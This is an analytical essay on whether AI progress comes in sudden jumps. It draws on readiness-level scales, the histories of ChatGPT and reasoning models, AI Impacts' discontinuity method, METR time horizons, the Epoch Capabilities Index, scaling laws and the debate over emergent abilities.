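In *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009) also grade the connections between components. Their integration readiness level (IRL) runs from 1 to 9.

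| IRL | State of the connection between two components |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Developers have chosen a medium for it |
| 2 | The components can influence each other through it |
| 3 | They can exchange data that both can interpret |
| 4 | A check confirms that the data received match the data sent |
| 5 | At least one component can start, manage and end the exchange |
| 6 | The components can label, structure and translate the information, including its units |
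| 7 | The connection meets its requirements, such as speed and reliability |
| 8 | It has worked in a test of the whole system |
| 9 | It has worked in real operation |

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies that engineers had evaluated separately used different units of measurement. A connection between two such technologies could pass the check at level 4, because the numbers received would match the numbers sent, but it would fail at level 6.

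These definitions fit software better than they fit a cooling pipe or a bracket, as Ross (2016) points out in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research*. Popovich (2025) writes in *The TRA Tool* that later versions define levels 4 to 9 mainly by the test environment, as TRLs do.

### The system readiness level

Sauser and colleagues combine the two scales into a system readiness level (SRL). They divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that each lies between 0 and 1. A connection that the design doesn't include counts as 0, and each component's connection to itself counts as 1. They then multiply the matrix of IRLs by the column of TRLs:

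[SRL] = [IRL] × [TRL]

For component i in a system of n components, this means

SRL(i) = IRL(i,1) × TRL(1) + IRL(i,2) × TRL(2) + ... + IRL(i,n) × TRL(n)

They divide each result by the component's number of connections, including the one to itself. The average of these figures is the SRL of the whole system.

Suppose a company is building a robot that folds laundry. A camera finds the cloth, a control program chooses the movements and a gripper carries them out. The camera and the gripper are at TRL 6, but the control program is only at TRL 3. The program connects to the camera and to the gripper, which don't connect directly to each other. The engineers have brought both connections to IRL 7 using a simple stand-in for the program.

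The camera's calculation starts with its own level, 6/9 or 0.67. The control program adds 3/9 × 7/9, or 0.26, for a total of 0.93. Dividing that by the camera's two connections, counting the one to itself, gives 0.46. The gripper's figure is the same and the control program's is about the same, so the robot's SRL is 0.46.

The next table shows what happens when the company finishes one component at a time. The minimum includes the two connections, which stay at level 7.

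| Stage | Camera | Control program | Gripper | Minimum | SRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Better camera | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Better gripper | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Better control program | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0.79 |

The minimum stays at 3 while the camera and the gripper improve, then jumps to 7 when the control program does. If the company improves the control program first, the minimum rises from 3 to 6 at once, stays at 6 when the camera improves, and reaches 7 only when the gripper does too. The size of a jump therefore depends on how ready the other parts are, as well as on the part that has just improved.

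The rule alone doesn't turn slow progress into fast progress. If the control program gains one level a year, the robot also takes four years to go from level 3 to level 7. A jump requires another cause, such as the last part improving quickly, the company buying it ready-made, or customers having no use for a robot below level 7.

A system's SRL can also rise quickly when its parts are joined. Popovich, who works on spacecraft, used planned dates for each component and connection to project how a system's SRL would grow. The projected SRL rises sharply when engineers start to assemble and test the complete system, because components can then go from TRL 6 to 8 and connections from IRL 4 to 8.

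### Whether anyone can multiply readiness levels

The laundry robot has an SRL of 0.63 when its camera and gripper are at TRL 9 and its control program is at TRL 3. It has the same SRL when the camera and gripper are at TRL 6 and the program is at TRL 7. The first version has no control program that works outside an experiment, while the second is close to a full prototype. Both scores fall within the 0.60 to 0.79 range that Sauser and colleagues provisionally assign to a system in full development.

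Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, calls this kind of result a "flaw of averages". His deeper objection is that TRLs and IRLs are ordinal, so multiplying them is "meaningless", as he puts it in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (Kujawski, 2013).

In his example, component A is at TRL 9 and components B and C are at TRL 6. The connection between A and B is only at IRL 1, the one between B and C is at IRL 7, and the SRL is 0.52. Adding a fully mature connection between A and C raises the SRL to 0.58, although the connection between A and B has not improved. Component C's own figure rises from 0.59 to 0.73, which is higher than its TRL alone would give (6/9, or 0.67).

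Sauser and colleagues compared their method to a student's grade point average, which also turns ordered grades into numbers. They accepted that the method shouldn't be used to compare different systems, just as a physics student's average doesn't compare well with a biology student's. Kujawski answers that schools don't multiply grades by each other. He adds that good marks in one subject can make up for bad marks in another, but a working camera can't make up for a missing control program. Sauser told him by email that the SRL was working well for the customers who used it.

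The grade comparison justifies only some uses of the SRL. As long as the design keeps the same connections, raising any component's level raises the SRL, whatever numbers stand for the levels, so a rising SRL is a valid sign of progress. But the size of the rise depends on those numbers, which can also affect the choice of which component to improve. Sauser and colleagues wanted managers to use the SRL for such choices, including moving money from components that are ahead to those that are behind.

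Managers can make many of those choices without the multiplication. Kujawski suggests reporting the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL side by side, which gives 6 and 1 in his example and identifies the bad connection. He admits that this doesn't estimate the time or cost of fixing it. In *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (2013), McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues favour tropical algebra, a kind of arithmetic that typically replaces addition with taking the smaller number. Ross revised the SRL so that no component can score above its own TRL, but he still averages the component scores.

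Popovich considers both the minimum and the average readiness level too simple a measure for a complex system. His software reports both, along with a list of the components at the lowest level. That list is probably the most useful part for a manager, because it shows which components need attention. Discussing the assessment may also be more useful than the number it produces. Sauser found that assessments led to useful conversations within teams, and that programmes tended to underestimate the work of joining parts together.

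### The ingredients of ChatGPT

ChatGPT combined a pretrained language model, training to follow instructions, and a chat interface. OpenAI released GPT-3, the best-known early pretrained language model, in May 2020. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Users could often avoid this by including examples of the desired behaviour in their request.

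OpenAI then trained its models to follow instructions without needing examples. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* dates the first such version of GPT-3 to 2021 and InstructGPT, the better-known version, to January 2022. For InstructGPT, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning.

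The chat interface was the oldest part, since companies had put chatbots on their websites for years. But OpenAI had to adapt the model to conversation. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the InstructGPT data. OpenAI started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. It released ChatGPT that November, 30 months after GPT-3 and ten months after InstructGPT.

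Two of the people who built ChatGPT thought its success came from the final step in its development. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (March 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that ChatGPT differed little from earlier models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use. His colleague Liam Fedus credited the conversational data. If they are right, the underlying ability had existed for months, but the public noticed it only when the product became easy to use.

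Obsolete gives more credit to instruction following, which it calls "the unlock" that created the ChatGPT moment. This explanation seems incomplete, because developers could use instruction-following models for at least ten months before ChatGPT without a comparable public response. Instruction following could still have been essential without being the last component to arrive.

The evidence for the last part is also weak, because the dialogue training, the public chat page and the free access all arrived together, and the base model was newer than GPT-3. Nobody tested the same chat page with the public using an earlier model. ChatGPT's rapid growth shows that the combination worked, but not which part mattered most.

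### The ingredients of reasoning models

Reasoning models combine a strong pretrained model, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and more computation per answer. All three existed separately before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Researchers were already using extra computation to get better answers from language models in 2021, when a team at OpenAI had one model write many solutions to each school mathematics problem and a second model pick the best. In early 2022, Google researchers showed that large models solved more problems when the prompt included examples with the steps written out. Later that year, Salesforce researchers used program tests to reward a language model for working code, but their model was tiny by today's standards. GPT-4, a much stronger pretrained model, became public in March 2023.

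The clearest evidence about the final step comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025, it reported applying reinforcement learning directly to a model it had released the month before, without further pretraining. The rewards came mostly from automatic checks of the answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training. Accuracy reached 86.7 percent when the company had the trained model answer each problem many times and took the most common answer.

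This is better evidence than the ChatGPT story, because the pretrained model was the same before and after. But it doesn't completely separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of extra computation, since the model also learned to write much longer answers during training. It also covers only one competition, in a field where a computer can easily check the answers.

The strength of the pretrained model mattered too. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a much smaller model, that model reached only 47 percent on the same competition. The training method already existed in 2022, but the Salesforce work that year had no comparable effect, perhaps because its model was too weak to benefit fully from the method.

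A strong model was not enough by itself either. Developers also had to find out how to make the parts work together, and 18 months passed between GPT-4 and o1-preview. In terms of integration readiness, the missing component may have been a connection. The gains then came quickly. Obsolete notes that OpenAI's second generation of reasoning models, announced in December 2024, improved by at least ten percentage points on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science benchmarks. The first generation had done the same only months earlier.

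### Where the explanation is weak

Many systems have a partial substitute for the missing component. Examples in a prompt partly replaced instruction training, and taking the most common of many answers can partly replace better reasoning. The weakest-component rule can allow for this if it rates each function by the best available way to perform it:

system level = min over functions(max over the ways to perform that function)

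Suppose the laundry robot's camera and gripper are at TRL 9 and its control program is at TRL 3, but a person can steer the robot remotely with a system at TRL 9. The robot is then at TRL 7, limited only by its connections. When the control program later reaches TRL 7, the robot's TRL doesn't change, but the company can employ fewer operators. The advance lowers costs instead of causing a jump in readiness. Waymo's remote staff similarly let it run a taxi service before its cars could handle every situation alone.

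Developers also work on bottlenecks, which makes progress smoother. In the earlier table, the company raised the camera and the gripper by six levels in total before the robot's minimum moved. If it had always worked on the weakest part, the minimum would have risen with each of the first three steps and reached level 7 after six steps, though some steps may take more effort than others. Long flat periods followed by jumps are therefore most likely when developers don't know what is missing, when they need a discovery that more funding can't reliably produce, or when someone else, such as a regulator, controls the missing part.

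The most serious weakness of the missing-component explanation is that the component is easier to identify afterwards. Schulman emphasised usability, Fedus emphasised conversational data, and Obsolete emphasised instruction following. Each explanation sounds reasonable now. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and Fedus recalled that the company "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". If the people who added the last component didn't expect its effect, outsiders could hardly have predicted it from a list of components.

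The research on integration readiness has the same problem of hindsight. Sauser and colleagues cite a study that applied the scale to the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Ariane 5 rocket and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and found that it would have drawn attention to immature connections. But the researchers already knew how each case had turned out, which makes it much easier to see which connection deserved a low score.

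A fairer test would be to name the missing component before it arrives. Long-term memory, a known weakness of AI models, is a good candidate for the missing component in personal AI assistants. If it is the last one missing, assistants should become much better at learning users' routines soon after memory improves, even if their other abilities stay the same. If they don't, something else was missing too, such as judgement about when to act without being asked.

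## How to tell a jump from a trend

If personal assistants get better soon after their memory does, someone still has to judge whether the improvement was sudden. That requires a forecast of how good they would have been anyway. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an essay from a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out a method. Researchers choose a measure, extend its past trend to the date of the new advance and see how far the advance exceeds the prediction. Dividing the excess by the past rate of progress gives the size of the discontinuity in years:

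size in years = (actual value − value predicted by the trend) / past progress per year

In 2007, the top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs jumped by the equivalent of a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate. This method of sizing jumps leaves out measures that start at zero, because the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters.

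### Jumps in past technologies

High-temperature superconductors produced one of the larger jumps that AI Impacts documented. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked up to 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was about 35 kelvins, an average rise of 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 physicists found a material that worked at 93 kelvins, compared with the 35.4 expected from the trend.

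size = (93 − 35.4) / 0.41 = about 140 years

The size of a jump depends on which past progress is used to set the trend. The 1986 record for superconducting temperature was well above the earlier trend, and the average rate from 1911 to 1973 was only 0.31 kelvins a year. At that rate, the 1987 discovery equalled almost 190 years of progress. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgement in extrapolating past trends. The choice hardly matters for a jump this large, but it could determine whether a jump of one or two years appears at all.

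The group had verified about five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote the essay. Katja Grace, who led the work, published a larger survey of 38 trends in 2020. She and her colleagues found ten events that each produced a clear jump of more than 100 years, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain ones. About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump. But the researchers had chosen many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. In any given trend, large jumps occurred about once in a thousand years.

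Three of the ten events were structures that were enormous for their time: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge in New York. Four were faster ways to get a message, a person or a weapon across the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. The other three were the Paris Gun (a German First World War cannon that fired shells to record heights), the first nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor, so none of the ten was a computer program.

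Several of these jumps were less useful than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and the first transatlantic cable failed within weeks. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no obvious jump in explosive power per dollar.

### Why AI might or might not be an exception

AI Impacts started from the low rate of past jumps and asked whether AGI is different enough to make a jump more likely. It found none of the arguments for this convincing, but considered the question open.

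One argument for expecting a jump is that developers can copy software easily, so the first AGI system could soon become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can also spread to every computer, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but not cause one.

Another argument for expecting jumps builds on the weakest-component rule. By the time an AI system's weakest essential skill is good enough to replace a person, some of its other skills will be far better than any person's. A driverless car that is safe enough to sell might notice bicycles much better than any driver, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts answers that large jumps are rare, even though one technology often replaces another. It adds that people can use the mature skills early, as drivers already do with computer navigation,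 but concedes that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed.

The most general reply is that a jump in performance need not bring a jump in value for money. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would not. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical and has little evidence behind it. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is, and OpenAI apparently did not know this when it released ChatGPT.

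The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same question at length in 2021. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that the world economy would double in size over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected slightly weaker but already very valuable systems to come before an AI system that could transform the world. Investors would pay to improve the weaker systems, which would use up the easy gains. He thought large jumps happen mostly in fields where few people are trying to make progress.

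Yudkowsky thought that smooth progress on a technical measure could still have abrupt consequences. He has often used the example of the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. He also pointed to human evolution, in which brains a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to spaceflight without a series of half-successful space programmes. He doubted that the economy would give much warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI systems from having large effects.

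AI Impacts had already answered the point about evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, not science, so it may not have pushed apes towards the abilities in which people now excel. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. These replies weaken the analogy, but they don't apply to the reactor example, where the outcome jumps even though the inputs do change smoothly.

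Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet, because both expected very fast change at the end and disagreed mainly about the years before it. They did give odds on whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two, the ratio of their probabilities. The year before, a weaker Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point, which fits Christiano's expectation that weaker systems come first.

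### How Epoch AI calculates its index

Applying AI Impacts' method to AI requires a measure that lasts long enough to show a trend. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Once a benchmark saturates, the best models score close to the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining benchmarks, 41 of them by mid-2026.

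The calculation borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. The basic formula gives the chance that a student answers a question correctly:

probability = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, a, controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The function σ (sigma) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When ability equals difficulty, the student has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

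In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced the student with an AI model and the question with a whole benchmark, so their formula predicts a model's average score instead of its chance of getting one question right. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is, which makes it possible to compare models that took only one of the two.

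The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would not change how well they fit the data.

The S-shape explains why a single benchmark can mislead readers about how fast AI is improving. With a slope of 1, a model that improves from equal with the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it raises its score from 50 to 73 percent. The same gain from three units above to four raises the score only from 95 to 98 percent. With a slope of 5, a one-unit gain from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it raises the score from 8 to 92 percent. Slopes are steep when the questions are all about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability, while a test with a wide mix of questions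 covers a wider range but gives noisier results at each level.

The index also reduces each model to one number, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A company that moved its effort from images to code could therefore produce a jump in coding with no change in general ability.

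### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has units that people can understand, because it compares AI models with the time people need. Fithian and Drew Nguyen describe the procedure for the 228 tasks that METR used until this year:

1. METR writes software tasks with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Several software engineers attempt each task, typically about four. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the influence of very slow attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
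3. Each AI model attempts every task several times without help.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes, the curve is log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t). A larger α (alpha) means a more capable model, and β (beta) controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which is 2^(α/β) minutes.

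If α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve crosses 80 percent at about 13 minutes. How long the AI model takes doesn't affect either figure.

The human times have known biases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR paid its engineers $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Rewarding speed and ignoring failed attempts both make tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical engineer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend without changing its slope, whereas a bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such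 a bias by timing stronger engineers on harder tasks.

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date to find the doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double. METR gave its first estimate in March 2025, and *Time Horizon 1.1* added several more in January 2026.

| Date of estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
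| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. That is much shorter than the original seven months. It is also shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 (4.3 months) but longer than the one for models since 2024 (2.9 months), so whether the trend sped up during 2026 depends on which January figure one uses. The November estimate also comes from updated tests.

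### How the scale can create or remove a jump

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each has twice the time horizon of the last. The table shows each model's height on two charts of this series, as a share of the chart's full height. One chart has a linear axis, where each extra minute takes up the same space, and the other has a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space. The last column applies AI Impacts' formula to the linear chart, using a straight line from the first model to the one just before the new release.

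| Years since first model | Horizon | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis | Apparent jump on linear axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 minute | 2% | 0% | – |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 3% | 17% | – |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 6% | 33% | 0.5 years |
| 1.5 | 8 minutes | 13% | 50% | 0.8 years |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 25% | 67% | 1.2 years |
| 2.5 | 32 minutes | 50% | 83% | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 100% | 100% | 2.1 years |

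On the linear chart, the line stays near the bottom for two years and then rises steeply, so every release from the third onwards counts as a discontinuity. The same points form a straight line on the logarithmic chart, where no release is a discontinuity. Expressing the excess in years doesn't solve the problem, because the prediction depends on whether the trend is drawn on a linear or a logarithmic axis.

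ECI and the time horizon differ in much the same way. When Epoch AI launched ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would be a straight line in ECI but an eightfold yearly increase in the time horizon.

Past data on time horizons follow a logarithmic axis closely, but that axis treats every tenfold increase as equal. Fithian and Nguyen concluded in October 2026 that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Their curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did, particularly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from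 the GPT-4 period.

A quick rise from 4 to 15 minutes, almost two doublings, could therefore look like a jump on METR's chart even if ability had barely improved. Fithian and Nguyen also calculated each model's underlying ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, their results almost exactly matched METR's chart. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where the minutes are wrong. Fithian and Nguyen don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

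Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that calling an advance large requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. Benchmark scores show which of two models is better, but a small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Readiness levels have the same limitation. Epoch AI takes a different view of its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index.

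Lewis is right that curve fitting can't supply a natural unit. The fit shows only that a scale predicts scores well, and many stretched versions of that scale would put the models in the same order. But some comparisons don't depend on how the scale is stretched. If no rival matches a model's score for 18 months, the lead is 18 months on every version. Such a lead is still imperfect evidence of a jump, because it also depends on how hard the rivals were trying. Measures with their own units also avoid part of the problem. A taxi company can count collisions per million miles and compare two such counts without a theory of general capability.

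### Gaps between releases, full tests and chosen tasks

Even with an agreed scale, a steady trend can look jumpy if models arrive at irregular intervals. Two companies might each improve their technology by 12 ECI points a year. One releases a model every month and gains 1 point each time, while the other waits a year and gains 12 points at once. The yearly release looks like a breakthrough next to its predecessor, but its discontinuity is zero because the trend predicted 12 points by that date. Outside testers can also create gaps in the data. METR measures some models long after release and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

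Early in 2026, the test suite was nearly saturated, which made it harder to tell a jump from the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. At a doubling time of 131 days, that improvement should have taken about five months, so the new model was about two and a half months ahead of the trend.

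However, the uncertainty is much larger than the apparent jump. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would be no better than Opus 4.5 and two and a half months behind the trend, while at the high end it would be 13 months ahead. These figures treat the estimate for Opus 4.5 as exact, which it wasn't. The interval was so wide because few tasks were hard enough for the new model to fail, and because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

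The choice of tasks affects the trend as well as the individual scores. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although both estimates used mostly the same models. The change lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. METR thinks the new collection is better, but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

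Both collections also consist of tidy tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and that the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than 8. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that horizons depend on the kind of task and on whose times are used as the human baseline. A jump in one collection of tasks may therefore not appear in another.

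Short histories add to the uncertainty, because we can't identify a departure from a trend without enough earlier scores to establish the trend. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which was too little to rule out an acceleration.

A jump is also easy to confuse with an acceleration. After a jump, the trend continues at its old rate from a higher level, whereas an acceleration makes the trend steeper. The first few points after either can look the same. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws a METR chart of Anthropic's models with different models left out. Depending on which models were left out, the points could suggest a jump with the Mythos models, a steeper slope or both.

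Ho and colleagues tested how well an automated method can detect accelerations in AI capability scores. In simulated histories where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method detected the change within two to three months under realistic conditions. But in histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. On the real data, it placed a break in the spring of 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold increase they had set as the threshold. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to look for other evidence.

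## How gradual improvement can produce a sudden new skill

Even when a test score really jumps, the model behind it may have improved steadily. For example, the average prediction error of language models falls smoothly as developers spend more on training, but scores on particular tasks can stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

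A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the resources that go into training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, N_c is a constant fitted to the data, and α (alpha) controls how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar formulas hold for training data and for computation, as long as nothing else is in short supply. Some of the trends span a range of more than ten million to one.

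Nobody can predict text perfectly, so later laws include a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built a model called Chinchilla in 2022, used this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and by too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They recalculated the constants from 240 training runs read off a published chart and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

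With these constants, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.17. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.97. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 11 to 14 percent. Laws like this are accurate enough that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss in advance, but they don't predict which new tasks a model will be able to do.

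### Ten correct steps in a row

A small gain in accuracy has a large effect on tasks that need many correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps in a row with probability p^n.

| Success per step | Ten steps in a row | A hundred steps in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

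Raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 percent is enough to turn a ten-step task that usually fails into one that succeeds about nine times in ten.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. In practice, errors often share a cause. Suppose a model averages 80 percent per step because it gets every step right in eight tasks out of ten and every step wrong in the other two. It completes 80 percent of the tasks, rather than the 11 percent the calculation gives.

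The table's figures also apply only if all steps are equally hard and errors can't be corrected. If nine steps succeed 99 percent of the time and one succeeds 20 percent of the time, the average is 91 percent, but the task succeeds only 18 percent of the time. If all ten steps succeeded at the average rate, the task would succeed 39 percent of the time. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right and then fixes half of its mistakes has an effective success rate of 95 percent per step, which raises its success on ten steps from 35 to 60 percent.

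Multiplying the success rates of a task's steps doesn't fully explain a sudden rise in skill. For a task of ten or more steps, going from 10 to 90 percent success requires the error rate per step to fall about 20-fold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, doubling a model's size lowers its average loss by only 5 percent. If a skill appears after a few doublings, the errors on that task must have fallen much faster than the average loss, which multiplication doesn't explain.

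### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gives dozens of examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could not reliably add or subtract three-digit numbers, and scores first rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

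The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. On six tasks, loss improved in small models while their scores stayed close to chance. But they didn't think scoring explained everything, partly because some emergent abilities appeared on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to match a long answer exactly.

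Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a theory they could test. If loss falls smoothly, so that the chance of getting one token right is about exp(−L), then the chance of getting all k tokens of an answer right is about

accuracy ≈ exp(−L)^k

They acknowledged that the tokens aren't really independent, but the formula reproduced the general shape of the published charts.

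They then tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens instead, the same answers showed steady improvement. They also added more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. A short test can easily miss this because a model that gets one answer in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 percent of the time.

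Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in it appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full credit if the model assigned the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. The team also made image-processing networks appear to gain a skill suddenly by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff.

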